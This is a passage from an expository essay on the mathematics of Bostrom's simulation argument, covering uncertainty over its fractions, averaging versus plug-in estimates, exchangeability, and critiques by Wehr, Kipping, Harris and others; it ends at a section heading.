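So "close to zero" also has no fixed meaning for f_I. Suppose the 100 posthuman civilizations are the survivors of 1,000 that reached our level, so f_P is 0.1, and each interested civilization runs a billion simulations. An f_I of 0.01 sounds close to zero, but f_P × f_I × N_I is then a million and about 99.9999% of people are simulated. Simulated people are a minority only if f_I is below one in 100 million. Bostrom likewise says that if the interested civilizations create an enormous number of simulations, they must be correspondingly rare for the second alternative to hold.

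Someone who gives f_I and N_I separate distributions can easily make the mistake of multiplying their means. Suppose she gives each of the first two thresholds in the table a probability of one half. Her mean is 0.055 for f_I and about 550 million for N_I, and their product is about 30 million, three times the correct figure. The product is too large because the parameters have a negative covariance. A definition that makes one larger makes the other smaller. She could avoid the problem by giving a distribution for N directly. The split is still useful, because motives mainly affect f_I and computing power mainly affects N_I.

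### Which civilizations count

If only one posthuman civilization ever exists, f_I can only be 0 or 1. Someone who is 30% confident that this civilization will run simulations has a distribution with 30% of its weight on 1 and 70% on 0. A smooth curve with a mean of 0.3 puts its weight on values that f_I cannot have. With ten posthuman civilizations, the smallest value above zero is 0.1, so f_I can be close to zero only if it is exactly zero. If there are no posthuman civilizations, f_I is undefined, but f_P is then zero and the argument doesn't need f_I.

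Small numbers like these are a real possibility. The distributions that Sandberg and colleagues chose for the Drake equation gave a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, although Bostrom doesn't limit his count to that region. The average N doesn't have this problem, because for a single civilization it is just the number of simulations that civilization runs.

It is harder to decide whether to count simulated civilizations, since some of them might become posthuman and run simulations too. In his FAQ, Bostrom suggests that the simulators could step in before a simulated civilization used too much computing power, so that most civilizations would never run simulations. Suppose one original civilization runs a million simulations and halts each of them just before its people become posthuman. If we count only the original, f_P is 1. If we count every civilization, f_P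 is about one in a million, and the first alternative is true even though the simulators have survived and prospered. Bostrom's formula treats simulated people as copies of an original population, so both fractions have to be fractions of unsimulated civilizations, which we have never seen if we are simulated ourselves.

One critic also noted that the fractions f_P and f_I cover all civilizations at a human level of technology, while f_sim covers only people with human-type experiences. Suppose most technological civilizations consist of creatures with minds very unlike ours, and these civilizations survive and simulate their own ancestors, while the few human-like civilizations all die out. Then f_P and f_I are close to 1, N_I is enormous, and nobody with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

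Restricting both fractions to civilizations whose people are like us fixes the problem. But a narrower class contains fewer civilizations, and if there are few enough, f_I can again take only a handful of values.

### Infinitely many civilizations

An infinite universe might contain infinitely many interested civilizations and infinitely many uninterested ones, and infinity divided by infinity is undefined. Listing the civilizations and finding the limit of the interested fraction among the first n doesn't solve this, because the limit depends on the order of the list. If interested and uninterested civilizations alternate, the fraction approaches one half as n grows. If one interested civilization follows every 99 uninterested ones, it approaches 0.01, even though both lists include every civilization exactly once.

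Most work on the argument avoids the problem by assumption. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, assume that everything is finite. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, assumes a finite number of people and notes that reasoning from frequencies runs into serious difficulties without that assumption.

Bostrom proposes using densities. He considers the fraction of observations of a given kind inside a sphere around some point in spacetime, and takes the value this fraction approaches as the sphere grows without limit. For the simulation argument, he would centre the sphere on the computer that ultimately runs our simulation, at the bottom level of reality. He argues that we need a measure like this regardless of the simulation argument. In a big enough universe somebody makes every possible observation, so we can test a scientific theory only if we can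 say which observations are typical.

Physical distance is a less arbitrary way to order things than a list, but the fraction inside the sphere need not approach a limit. Suppose that space consists of shells around the starting point, each with ten times the volume of everything inside it, and that the shells alternate between having only interested civilizations and only uninterested ones. As the sphere grows, the interested fraction keeps swinging between about 8% and 92%. In a universe that looks much the same everywhere on large scales, the fraction would approach a limit, so f_I would be well defined as a limiting density. However, Bostrom applies his rule to observations, which gives f_sim without using f_I.

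### Civilizations that choose alike

Suppose there are exactly 1,000 posthuman civilizations, we agree on what counts as interest, and our expected value for f_I is 0.01. On average, then, ten of them run simulations. That is not enough to determine the probability that none does:

| How the civilizations choose | Probability that none runs simulations | Credence that a second one does, after learning that one does |
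|---|---|---|
| Each independently, with probability 1% | 0.00004 | 1% |
| 10% probability that conditions favour simulation, in which case each chooses it with probability 10%; otherwise none does | 0.90 | 10% |
| One common cause settles it for all, with a 1% probability that all do | 0.99 | 100% |

The figure in the first row is 0.99 to the power of 1,000. The common cause in the last row might be a moral truth that every sufficiently intelligent species discovers, or a danger in running simulations that all of them recognize. The second alternative is that almost no posthuman civilizations run simulations. The probability of its most extreme version, that none do, goes from about one in 23,000 to 99% while the expected fraction stays the same. These differences also affect how confident we should be that we are simulated.

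We can still use distributions over f_I despite these figures, even though civilizations that copy or mirror each other are nothing like independent tosses of a coin. The result of de Finetti's that Leonard Savage used for repeated tosses shows this. It applies to *exchangeable* events, for which the probability of any pattern of results depends only on how many of each result it contains. Someone who regards ten civilizations as exchangeable would give the same probability to "only the first and fourth run simulations" as to "only the second and ninth run simulations".

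De Finetti proved that if a person's credences about an endless sequence of yes-or-no events are exchangeable, they are the same as if each event had the same unknown probability p, with a distribution μ over the possible values of p. In symbols, her probability that k particular civilizations run simulations and n − k other particular ones do not is

∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dμ(p)

which is the probability of that pattern for a given p, averaged over μ. The theorem also guarantees that the fraction of yeses settles down to a limit as the sequence goes on, and that μ is her distribution for that limit. There is only one μ that fits her credences.

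A distribution over an unknown fraction is legitimate because it summarizes credences about individual civilizations. Each of these credences is about something that either happens or doesn't. Using the distribution doesn't require believing that civilizations have a real propensity p, and de Finetti himself denied that objective chances exist.

The right-hand column of the table gives a way to find the spread of μ. If m is the mean of μ and σ² its variance, the credence that a second civilization runs simulations, given that one does, is (m² + σ²)/m. An answer of 1% means the variance is zero, and an answer of 100% means it is the largest possible with that mean.

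The common-cause case still has a distribution, with 99% of its weight at 0 and 1% at 1. Dependence among civilizations is an argument against a narrow distribution. Someone who thinks all civilizations face much the same considerations should prefer a distribution with most of its weight near 0 and 1, such as the Haldane prior.

But exchangeability can fail. If we knew that some posthuman civilizations were dictatorships and others were loose federations, swapping a dictatorship for a federation would change our credences, so we would want a separate unknown fraction for each type. Exchangeability also fails if earlier civilizations influence later ones and we know which came first.

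The restriction to endless sequences matters too. Suppose there are only two civilizations, and whichever becomes posthuman first will run simulations and stop the other from doing so. We don't know which will be first, so we treat the two as exchangeable, but no distribution over p fits. For it to be impossible that both run simulations, p must be 0, and for it to be impossible that neither does, p must be 1. The fraction still exists and is exactly one half, but we cannot treat the two civilizations as independent draws with the same unknown probability p.

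Bostrom relies on something like a common p when he writes that our creating ancestor simulations would be strong evidence against the first two alternatives. If every civilization chose independently with a known probability of 1%, our running simulations would be no evidence about the other 999. In the middle row of the table, our running them would raise our expected fraction for the others from 1% to 10%. Humanity's choice is good evidence about other civilizations only to the extent that we think something they share with us affects their choices.

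### What it would take for almost nobody to be interested

Bostrom argues that f_I can be close to zero only if advanced civilizations converge strongly, with something pushing nearly all of them toward the same choice. If many civilizations decide independently, f_I will be close to the average probability that a civilization chooses to run simulations, and that probability would have to be minute to offset a billion simulations from each interested civilization. *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom 2009), a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, makes this convergence part of the second alternative itself.

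Bostrom considers two forms the second alternative might take. Civilizations might all come to think it wrong to create simulated people who suffer. But we tend to regard human existence as good, and moral agreement would not be enough unless society could enforce a ban on everyone. Alternatively, posthumans might all lose the desire to run simulations, because they might have nothing to learn from simulating us and might get pleasure far more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centres. Bostrom concludes that if the second alternative is true, posthuman societies do not contain fairly wealthy individuals who have human-like desires and are free to act on them.

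Convergence has to extend to individuals because the simulations would take so little computing power that individuals could run them. Suppose a civilization has a million members who could each run simulations, and each independently has one chance in 100,000 of wanting to. The probability that nobody wants to is about 0.00005. A general lack of interest would therefore not be enough to prevent simulations. That would require either a ban or a loss of interest with hardly any exceptions.

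The philosopher Preston Greene has proposed a different common cause. If running simulations might lead a civilization's own simulators to shut it down, every civilization has a reason not to start. A note on Bostrom's website, *The Simulation Argument*, acknowledges that this would support the second alternative but argues that the convergence would have to be very strong, because it would fail if even a tiny fraction of posthuman civilizations cared more about creating simulations than about reducing that risk.

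However, the fact that simulations would take few resources is a weaker reason to expect them than it seems. A posthuman civilization could do an astronomical number of things that each take few resources, but it could not do them all, so its members would need a reason to choose simulations. Whatever makes civilizations alike could also lead them all to run simulations, or all to avoid them. The second alternative's need for convergence counts heavily against it for someone who expects civilizations to differ, and much less for someone who expects advanced minds to reach the same conclusions.

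### Probabilities in the draft, fractions in the paper

In his 2001 draft, Bostrom equated humanity's probability of extinction with the fraction of civilizations that go extinct. By 2003, he had replaced the probability with the fraction. Common causes also explain why this change matters. If civilizations are exchangeable, our credence that any one of them will go extinct equals the mean of our distribution for the fraction, so the two are equal as estimates. But the formula requires the fraction itself, which may be far from its mean if common causes affect many civilizations.

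Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the laws of physics permit an easily made weapon that destroys every civilization. Suppose also that if there is no such weapon, every civilization becomes posthuman and runs ten million simulations on average. Our credence that humanity will go extinct early is then 0.5, and the draft's formula gives a 99.99998% probability that we are simulated. But nobody is simulated if the weapon is possible, and almost everybody is if it isn't, so the average is about 50%, provided that we don't also treat our own existence as evidence for the world with more people in it.

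In this example, extinction is not nearly certain, interested civilizations are not rare, and it is not nearly certain that we are simulated. According to the draft, nobody can consistently hold those three opinions together, but the example shows that someone can. The example does not refute the 2003 version, which is stated in fractions, because either f_P is 0 or f_sim is close to 1, and we don't know which.

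Bostrom's derivation and conclusion in 2003 use fractions, but the abstract still states the alternatives as probabilities, for example that humanity is "very likely" to go extinct or that we are "almost certainly" living in a simulation. His 2025 FAQ repeats that wording. His advice to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives fits the fractions better, because someone who is one third confident that f_P is close to zero need not consider extinction very likely.

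### Civilizations of unequal size

The formula for f_sim contains no population figures because Bostrom used the same average population for original and simulated histories, so the two cancel. In 2011, Bostrom and Kulczycki pointed out that using the same average is a mistake if the civilizations that run simulations are unusually small. Suppose one civilization dies out after 990 billion people have lived in it. Another becomes posthuman after 10 billion people have lived in it and runs 100 simulations of its history. Then f_P is one half, f_I is 1 and N_I is 100, so the formula gives an f_sim of 98%. But 1,000 billion people live in simulations and 1,000 billion don't, so the true figure is 50%.

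With more lopsided numbers, all three alternatives can be false together. For example, if one civilization of 10^18 people dies out, while 99 civilizations of 100 billion people each become posthuman and run 1,000 simulations apiece, then f_P is 99%, f_I is 100%, and only about 1% of people are simulated.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent patches. One assumes that civilizations that never run many simulations do not have astronomically larger populations, before any posthuman stage, than civilizations that do. In their example, "astronomically larger" means a million times larger. If the civilizations that run many simulations typically have at least 100 billion people before becoming posthuman, the others would need to average more than 10^17 people to violate the assumption. Even at a steady population of 20 billion, reaching that total would take about 100 million years, and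 Bostrom and Kulczycki think a species like ours would have died out or become posthuman long before then.

The other patch uses what we know about our own place in history. Suppose you rank everyone by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor, and your rank is one billion. Any history with such a processor and at least a billion births contains exactly one person of that rank, however large its population. If we compare only people of that rank, each of these histories counts once, so population size no longer matters. The patch works only if a substantial fraction of the histories that lead to simulations contain such a person, and if we have no further information that marks us as unsimulated.

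Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of information that would help us tell whether we are in a simulation. Suppose we had reason to think that civilizations that ever run simulations do so within a year of building their first one-megahertz processor, and that they shut down any simulated civilization that fails to do the same within a few years. We have had such processors for decades without running any simulations, so our continued existence would be evidence that we are not in one.

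If everything is finite, f_sim also has an exact formula that needs no patch. It is a/(a + 1), where a is the average number of simulations per human-level civilization, weighted by each civilization's population. In the example with the 990 billion people, a is 1, because the civilization that runs 100 simulations has only 1% of the population. The patches are still useful because we have no direct knowledge of a, and they let us infer that it is large from the claim that f_P and f_I are not close to zero.

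### How many simulations make a significant number

To prove that their first patch works, Bostrom and Kulczycki need a threshold, so they count a civilization as interested only if it runs at least N simulations. N is now a cutoff instead of an average. They also define "close to zero" as below 1% for f_P and f_I, and "close to one" as above 99% for f_sim.

Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, tried to write the proof in formal logic and found that the text and the appendix use different assumptions. The text assumes that the populations differ by a factor of at most one million, while the appendix assumes a factor of at most N divided by one million, which is a much stronger restriction unless N is above a trillion. Under the text's assumption, the proof needs N to be greater than about 0.99 trillion.

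The figure comes from the worst case in which f_P and f_I are both still 1%. For every civilization that runs at least N simulations, there are 99 other posthuman civilizations that don't. Those 100 are 1% of all human-level civilizations, so another 9,900 never become posthuman. That makes 9,999 civilizations without significant numbers of simulations, each with a million times the population of the one that has them. Measured in populations of that one civilization, the unsimulated people number 9,999 million plus one. For simulated people to outnumber them by more than 99 to 1, the civilization must run more than

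99 × 9,999,000,001 = 989,901,000,099

simulations. Wehr also proves that no smaller bound would do. If the populations were equal, the same calculation would give 990,000.

A posthuman civilization may be able to run a trillion simulations. By Bostrom's estimates, a computer with the mass of a large planet could do it in somewhere between 17 minutes and 12 days. But with the threshold set that high, the second alternative holds if fewer than 1% of posthuman civilizations run about a trillion simulations, so a civilization that runs 100 billion counts as uninterested. The alternative no longer requires posthumans to be very unlike us, which makes it much easier to believe. Wehr objects that readers accept the argument by taking "a significant number" to be modest when they judge the second alternative, although the proof requires it to be almost a million times the "astronomically large" difference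 in population.

One reader replied that one sentence in the text misstates the assumption, and that an astronomically large number divided by a million is still astronomically large. This reply saves the proof, but the problem with the second alternative remains. Allowing for very unequal populations requires a high threshold, which makes it more likely that almost no civilization reaches it.

Wehr looks for the settings that make the argument strongest. He asks only that more people be simulated than not, assumes that the two groups of civilizations contain people in our position equally often, and requires half of the posthuman civilizations to reach the threshold. With the 99% figure for extinction unchanged, the threshold falls to 200 simulations.

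Even so, Wehr suspects that most posthuman civilizations would run fewer than 200 simulations. He expects them to regard the suffering involved as monstrous and to have little to gain from such a simulation if they are advanced enough to build it. He also argues that running one simulation mostly requires effort from intelligent agents, while running many mostly requires energy. If computing power is as abundant for posthumans as Bostrom estimates, a civilization that has built one simulation could easily run thousands more. The threshold would then matter less than Wehr's other calculations suggest, because few civilizations would stop between one simulation and a million.

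He objects to the second patch too. Besides her place in history, a person knows that she lives on a single planet whose nations have enough nuclear weapons to destroy it, and civilizations like that may be less likely to survive and run simulations. If so, people in her position are more often unsimulated than you would expect from birth ranks alone. How much this matters again depends on how rare simulating civilizations are and how many simulations each one runs. If only one in a million civilizations with a history like ours ran simulations, but each of those ran 100 million, there would still be 100 simulated histories for every original.

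## The probability of being simulated when that fraction is uncertain

Bostrom's three-way conclusion doesn't require a point estimate of f_I or any other quantity. Bostrom and Kulczycki counted a fraction below 1% as close to zero and one above 99% as close to one. Suppose the interested civilizations run more than 990,000 ancestor simulations each on average. If f_P and f_I are both at least 1%, the product f_P f_I N_I is more than 0.0001 × 990,000 = 99, so f_sim is more than 99%. At least one of the three alternatives therefore holds whatever the true values of f_P and f_I are.

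Since this is true for every combination of values, it is true under every distribution over them, whether or not the parameters depend on each other. The argument requires only that a person's credences in the three alternatives add up to at least 1. If she isn't sure that N_I is above 990,000, the sum must be at least her credence that it is. The sum can be more than 1 because more than one alternative can be true. For example, if f_P is 0.5% and every posthuman civilization runs a billion simulations, almost no civilization becomes posthuman and almost everybody lives in a simulation.

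Summaries of the argument often skip this step. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, attributes to Bostrom the conclusion that simulated minds would vastly outnumber biological ones, so each of us is far more likely to be simulated. That follows only if the first two alternatives are false. To get a probability of being simulated, a person needs a credence for each possible value of f_sim and a rule for turning that fraction into a credence that she is simulated.

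### From a fraction to a credence

Bostrom's rule is the bland indifference principle. Writing Cr for credence, SIM for the claim that one lives in a simulation, and a vertical bar for "given", it is

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Birch points out in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism* that Bostrom argues for this principle independently of the three alternatives, so one can accept the alternatives and reject the principle.

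Besides the comparison with an undetected DNA sequence, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* gives two arguments that one's credence in being simulated should equal the fraction of people who are. First, if 99% of people live in simulations and everybody bets that they do, 99% win. Second, if everybody lives in a simulation, one can deduce that one does too, so credence should approach certainty gradually as the fraction approaches 100%, with no sudden jump at the end.

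The principle covers people whose experiences are exactly alike, and also people who merely have human-type experiences, provided we know of nothing in those experiences that separates the simulated from the rest. Brian Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* (2003) shows why a condition like this is needed. Someone who knows that few people like spaghetti westerns can still be confident that she likes them, because what she knows about herself should outweigh the proportion. So the principle applies to us only if we have no comparable information about whether we are simulated.

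A newer objection comes from cosmology. Some theories imply that random fluctuations produce enormous numbers of *Boltzmann brains*, short-lived brains with false memories of lives like ours. If they outnumber ordinary people, indifference seems to imply that each of us is probably a Boltzmann brain. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) consider replacing indifference with a bias toward some of the people one might be. They find that this helps against the sceptic but creates other problems, for example with the principle of reflection, which, much like Skyrms's martingale property, ties present credences to expected future ones.

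If a person accepts the bland principle, the rest is the commuter's calculation for the flat tyre, applied to f_sim:

Cr(SIM) = Σ Cr(f_sim = x) × x = E[f_sim]

Her credence that she lives in a simulation is therefore the averaged result, the mean of f_sim. The plug-in result, which puts the means of f_P, f_I and N_I into the formula, is a different quantity.

### Averaging over f_I

The two results differ because f_sim levels off as the product f_P f_I N_I grows. As the product rises from 0 to 99, f_sim rises from 0 to 0.99, and any further increase adds less than 0.01. High values of f_I therefore can't make up for low ones in the average, and by Jensen's inequality the formula evaluated at the mean product is never below the averaged result.

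To see how large the gap can be, suppose every civilization becomes posthuman, so f_P is 1, and each interested civilization runs a million simulations. Only f_I is uncertain.

| Distribution for f_I | Mean of f_I | Plug-in result | f_sim at the median of f_I | Averaged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.99999 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.999998 | 0.999998 | 0.99999 |
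| Log-uniform from 10^-12 to 1 | 0.036 | 0.99997 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-uniform from 10^-24 to 1 | 0.018 | 0.99994 | 0.000001 | 0.25 |

In the top row, either all posthuman civilizations run simulations or none do. Nobody is simulated in nine cases out of ten, so the credence should be 0.1, but the plug-in result is close to 1. Under the uniform distribution, averaging makes almost no difference, because f_I has only a one-in-a-million chance of being below one in a million, and f_sim is therefore close to 1 almost everywhere.

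For the log-uniform rows, let a be the lower limit of the range and write N for N_I. The density of f_I at a value f is 1/(f ln(1/a)), and f_sim at that value is Nf/(1 + Nf). Multiplying them cancels the f:

E[f_sim] = (1/ln(1/a)) × ∫ N/(1 + Nf) df, from a to 1

The integral of N/(1 + Nf) is ln(1 + Nf), so

E[f_sim] = ln((1 + N)/(1 + Na)) / ln(1/a)

With N at a million and a at 10^-12, this is 13.8/27.6, or 0.5. Lowering a to 10^-24 doubles the denominator and barely changes the numerator, so the result falls to 0.25.

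The averaged result is roughly the credence that f_I is above one in a million, because at that value the simulated and unsimulated populations are equal. A couple of orders of magnitude higher, nearly everyone is simulated, and a couple lower, nearly no one is. Six of the twelve orders of magnitude in the third row lie above one in a million, as do six of the twenty-four in the fourth. Someone estimating how likely she is to be simulated needs the probability that f_I is small enough to cancel N_I, rather than a best guess at f_I.

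More computing power raises the averaged result substantially only if that small-but-not-zero region has a good deal of probability. If interested civilizations ran a billion simulations each, the averaged result in the third row would rise to 0.75. In the top row it would stay at 0.1, because running more simulations per interested civilization has no effect if no civilization is interested.

The bottom row also depends on an enormous number of civilizations, since an f_I of 10^-24 requires at least 10^24 posthuman ones. If there are only 1,000, a single one that runs a million simulations is enough to make f_sim 0.999, so the credence in being simulated is almost exactly the credence that at least one of the thousand runs them. An expected f_I of 0.01 is compatible with very different values of that credence. The plug-in result is 0.9999 in every case, but the averaged result is 0.9998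 if the civilizations choose independently, 0.10 if there is a 10% probability that conditions favour simulation, and 0.01 if one common cause determines whether all of them run simulations or none do.

All this supposes that a hypothesis doesn't gain credence merely by containing more people. Under the self-indication assumption, it does. In the top row of the table, the hypothesis that every posthuman civilization runs simulations contains a million and one times as many people as its rival, so its odds rise from 1 to 9 to more than 100,000 to 1, and the credence in being simulated becomes 0.99999. That is exactly the plug-in result. In general, if the hypotheses agree on the number of unsimulated people, weighting them by population gives E[P]/(E[P] + 1), where P is the product f_P f_I N_I, and this is the formula evaluated at the mean product. So the plug-in result is right for someone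 who accepts the self-indication assumption, and for her the spread of the distribution really is irrelevant. (Thomas reaches a high credence by another route, averaging on the supposition that one is not simulated.)

Lincoln Cannon's *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator* (2025) shows how easily the averaging step can be left out. It correctly states the indifference principles conditionally. For instance, given that a fraction x of human-like civilizations become superhuman, the credence that ours will not become superhuman should be 1 − x. Cannon then concludes, without averaging over the possible fractions, that at least one of three credences must be close to 1: that our world will never become superhuman, that it will become superhuman but abstain from creating worlds like ours, or that a superhuman civilization computed our world.

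This doesn't follow for somebody who is unsure of the fractions. Suppose she is certain that every civilization becomes superhuman, and thinks it equally likely that all of them or none of them run simulations. Her three credences are then 0, 0.5 and about 0.5. Cannon's calculator takes a single value for each fraction, so she would have to enter 0.5 for the fraction that choose to run simulations. With a million simulations for each civilization that runs them, the formula would return 99.9998%.

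### Evidence and bias

In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) describe f_sim as a baseline to adjust for other evidence using Bayes' rule. Our world has lasted a long time and seems to behave consistently, which is some evidence that it is real. They consider the size of this adjustment virtually impossible to evaluate, but concede that it does not defeat Bostrom's argument, because there would be so many simulated minds.

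The adjustment can greatly change the result for someone who is unsure of f_I. Suppose, for illustration, that a world as orderly as ours is 1,000 times as probable for an unsimulated person as for a simulated one. If a person started from the plug-in result in the third row, 0.99997, the evidence would cut her odds of being simulated from about 36,000 to 1 to 36 to 1, and she would still be 97% confident that she was simulated. If she started from the averaged result of 0.5, her probability would fall to 0.1%. The evidence has more effect in the second case because she gives serious credence to hypotheses on which hardly anyone is simulated, and those hypotheses would lead her to expect an orderly world.

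Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard suggest that the absence of aliens may be the most convincing evidence for a simulation, since simulators who saved computing power by simplifying everything far from Earth would leave no room for life there. But on the distributions that Sandberg and colleagues chose for the Drake equation, the probability of there being no aliens in the galaxy is about one half even without simulators. Their absence could therefore favour a simulation by at most about 2 to 1.

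A bias of the kind Dogramaci and colleagues discuss would change the credence less than evidence of the same strength, because evidence would also make a person more confident that simulations are rare. Suppose she considers herself 1,000 times as likely to be any given unsimulated person as any given simulated one. For each value of the fractions, this has the same effect as dividing N_I by 1,000. In the third row, simulated people would then matter only if f_I were above one in a thousand, and the averaged result would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

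### Dividing credence among three alternatives

Because we know so little, Bostrom advised readers in 2003 to divide their credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. If "close to zero" means close enough to offset N_I, this gives a credence of about one third in being simulated, and Thomas reads Bostrom that way. This credence is an average over the three alternatives. Someone who follows the advice has a mean of about 2/3 for f_P and, if there are posthuman civilizations, a mean of about 1/2 for f_I. With a million simulations per interested civilization, putting these means into the formula would instead give 0.999997.

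The advice doesn't follow from the bland indifference principle. Bostrom stresses that the principle applies only to which person one is, when one has no information about that, and not to which of several hypotheses is true. He therefore thinks it avoids Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if all pairs of endpoints are equally likely, 1/2 if all distances from the centre are, and 1/4 if all midpoints are.

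Dividing credence evenly among hypotheses is open to the same objection. Someone who combines the first two alternatives into "nobody runs simulations" before dividing evenly gets 1/2, while someone who splits the second into moral bans and loss of interest gets 1/4. Both know as little as the person who says 1/3, and dividing evenly gives them no reason to prefer one of the three answers.

In his FAQ, Bostrom no longer recommends splitting credence evenly among the three propositions. He notes that many people find one of them obviously true but disagree about which, and he thinks many of these people are overconfident. Their disagreement is a good reason to spread one's credence, though it doesn't favour equal thirds over any other spread. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom put the probability of being simulated at around 20% in 2005, and the philosopher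 David Chalmers put it at around 25% in 2022.

Evidence about any one alternative changes the probabilities of all three. In Bostrom's example, humanity approaches technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, which would make the first alternative less probable and the other two more probable. Someone who assigned each alternative a probability of one third and then ruled out the first would, without learning anything about simulations, raise her probability of living in one from one third to one half.

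Harris objects that the second alternative is much more probable than the other two, building on Greene's argument that civilizations would fear a shutdown by their own simulators. Harris adds that every level of simulation would draw on the finite computers of the unsimulated civilization, so a civilization that starts a simulation might overload the machine it lives in, either directly or through simulations that its simulated people later run. Harris contrasts this with climate change and nuclear weapons, where countries do badly because none gains by holding back alone, whereas a civilization that doesn't run simulations protects itself whatever the others do.

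Harris expects nearly all posthuman civilizations to abstain from running simulations, as the second alternative requires, because reasoning that is sound for one of them is sound for all. If someone found this persuasive enough to put 80% of her credence on the second alternative and split the rest evenly between the other two, her credence in being simulated would fall to about 10%. But the reason to abstain gets weaker as more civilizations act on it. If nearly all abstain, few people are simulated, and a civilization that knows this has little to fear from running simulations. Harris credits Greene with noticing this instability but still expects civilizations to choose caution.

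### Even odds on whether anyone runs simulations

The astronomer David Kipping did the averaging explicitly in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020). He combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into a "physical hypothesis", under which nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants. Under the rival hypothesis, an unsimulated civilization runs some number of simulated realities, a share of these each run the same number of their own, and so on until the computing power runs out. If the unsimulated civilization ran 1,000 and half of those each ran 1,000 more, the two generations would contain 1,000 + 500 × 1,000 = 501,000 simulated realities.

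Call the total number of simulated realities N. If simulations exist, the probability that ours is the unsimulated reality is 1/(N + 1), and if they don't, it is 1. Kipping weights the two hypotheses by their probabilities, a method called *Bayesian model averaging*. Our existence as thinking beings is certain on both, so it doesn't favour either, and the weights stay at their starting values. Kipping sets these at one half each and gets

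Cr(not simulated) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

This is 0.75 if there is one simulation and 0.500001 if there are 501,000. It is always above one half, so the credence in being simulated is always below it. (In the paper's discussion section, Kipping puts the probability of living in the unsimulated reality below 50%, which reverses the direction of the equation.)

Kipping's main target is the claim, made famous by Elon Musk, that the odds against our living in the unsimulated reality are a billion to one. That figure assumes that simulations exist, as Kipping says. The criticism is correct, and it is the same point that the first row of the table makes about f_I. The figure of one half, however, comes from the starting weights. If π is the credence that anyone ever runs simulations, Kipping's method gives a credence in being simulated of πN/(N + 1):

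| Credence that anyone runs simulations | If N = 1 | If N = 1,000 | If N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 33% | 17% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 90% | 90% |

Once N is large, the probability of being simulated is close to the prior probability that simulations are run. Kipping grants that even odds might be too generous to the simulation hypothesis, because it is a much more complex model, and calls one half the most generous probability the idea can have. That holds only if nobody should start with a prior above one half, and someone who expects civilizations to survive and to differ widely in their interests might well start higher.

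People who cite the result tend to leave out its dependence on the starting weights. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) refers to work that "formally estimates" the probability at a little under 50%. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* put the chances at about 50–50 and explained that most simulated realities would lack the computing power to run simulations of their own, a part of the model that hardly affects the answer.

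Kipping shows this by redoing the calculation with the evidence that humanity has not run any simulations. If each parent runs 1,000, about 99.9% of realities on the simulation hypothesis would be childless, compared with 100% on the physical hypothesis. The evidence therefore favours the physical hypothesis very slightly, and the probability that we are unsimulated becomes 0.50025. The calculation assumes that a civilization that hasn't run simulations yet never will, which rules out our being unsimulated and running them later. That possibility deserves some weight, but its probability is too small to change the result if N is large.

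Running simulations ourselves would greatly change the probability that we are simulated. The physical hypothesis would then be false, and the starting weights would no longer matter. In the example with 501,000 simulations, the unsimulated reality and 500 of the simulated ones run simulations, so the probability that we were the unsimulated one would fall from about one half to 1 in 501. A sentence in Kipping's paper reverses the direction here too. The fall in probability depends on whether simulated civilizations can run simulations. If none could, running one would prove that we were not simulated. Harris makes the related point that success in running a simulation counts against the hypothesis that we live in a simulation too constrained to allow it.

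### Simulations that contain computers

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard also conclude that the simulated fraction is probably below 50%, but their argument doesn't depend on starting weights. Their formula, which has the same form as Bostrom's, gives the number of simulated people for each unsimulated one as the product of three factors: the fraction of people in a civilization's history who have access to advanced computing, the share of that computing they devote to simulating minds, and the number of minds each of these people could simulate. They say that the formula, like the Drake equation, has too many factors that are hard to estimate, so they look for a limit that holds whatever the values are.

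The last factor is very large. By their figures, a computer with the mass of a human brain that used a billionth of the computing power physics allows could run about 10^25 human brains in real time. But if simulated people eventually build computers like that and use them fully, the machine at the bottom has to simulate those computers as well as the people's brains. Simulating one such person and her computer takes about as much computing power as simulating 10^25 brains, which is all that one person's computer at the bottom can provide.

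The simulated population therefore can't be larger than the real one, however powerful the computers are. Each simulated operation also takes more than one physical operation. If it takes ten, each level has less than a tenth of the population of the level that runs it, and fewer than 10% of all people are simulated. In Bostrom's formula, N_I would then be below 1, but the three-way conclusion depends on N_I being enormous.

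The limit applies only if simulators let their simulations run on into an age of advanced computing. Bostrom suggests that they would step in before a simulated civilization used too much computing power, which would avoid the extra demand. These shortened simulations also need so little computing power that they would dominate the count even if few simulators ran them. A person who spent just a millionth of her computing power on simulations that ended at our stage of history could still run about 10^19 brains, minus however many she gave up to simulate their surroundings. The limit therefore holds only if practically all simulators converge on letting their simulations run on. Someone who gives this an even chance, and is otherwise sure that civilizations survive and want to run simulations, should average an f_sim below 0.1 with one close to 1. She should then be about 50% to 55% confident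 that she is simulated.

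## Thomas's argument from the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people

If someone thinks there is a 10% probability that anyone ever runs simulations, and she averages f_sim over her uncertainty, she ends up about 10% confident that she is simulated. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas argues that even with such strong doubts, she may have to accept overwhelming odds that she is simulated. Thomas replaces f_sim, which cannot exceed 1, with the number of simulated people per unsimulated person, which can be enormous, and averages this ratio under the assumption that she is not simulated.

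### Why the argument starts from a supposition

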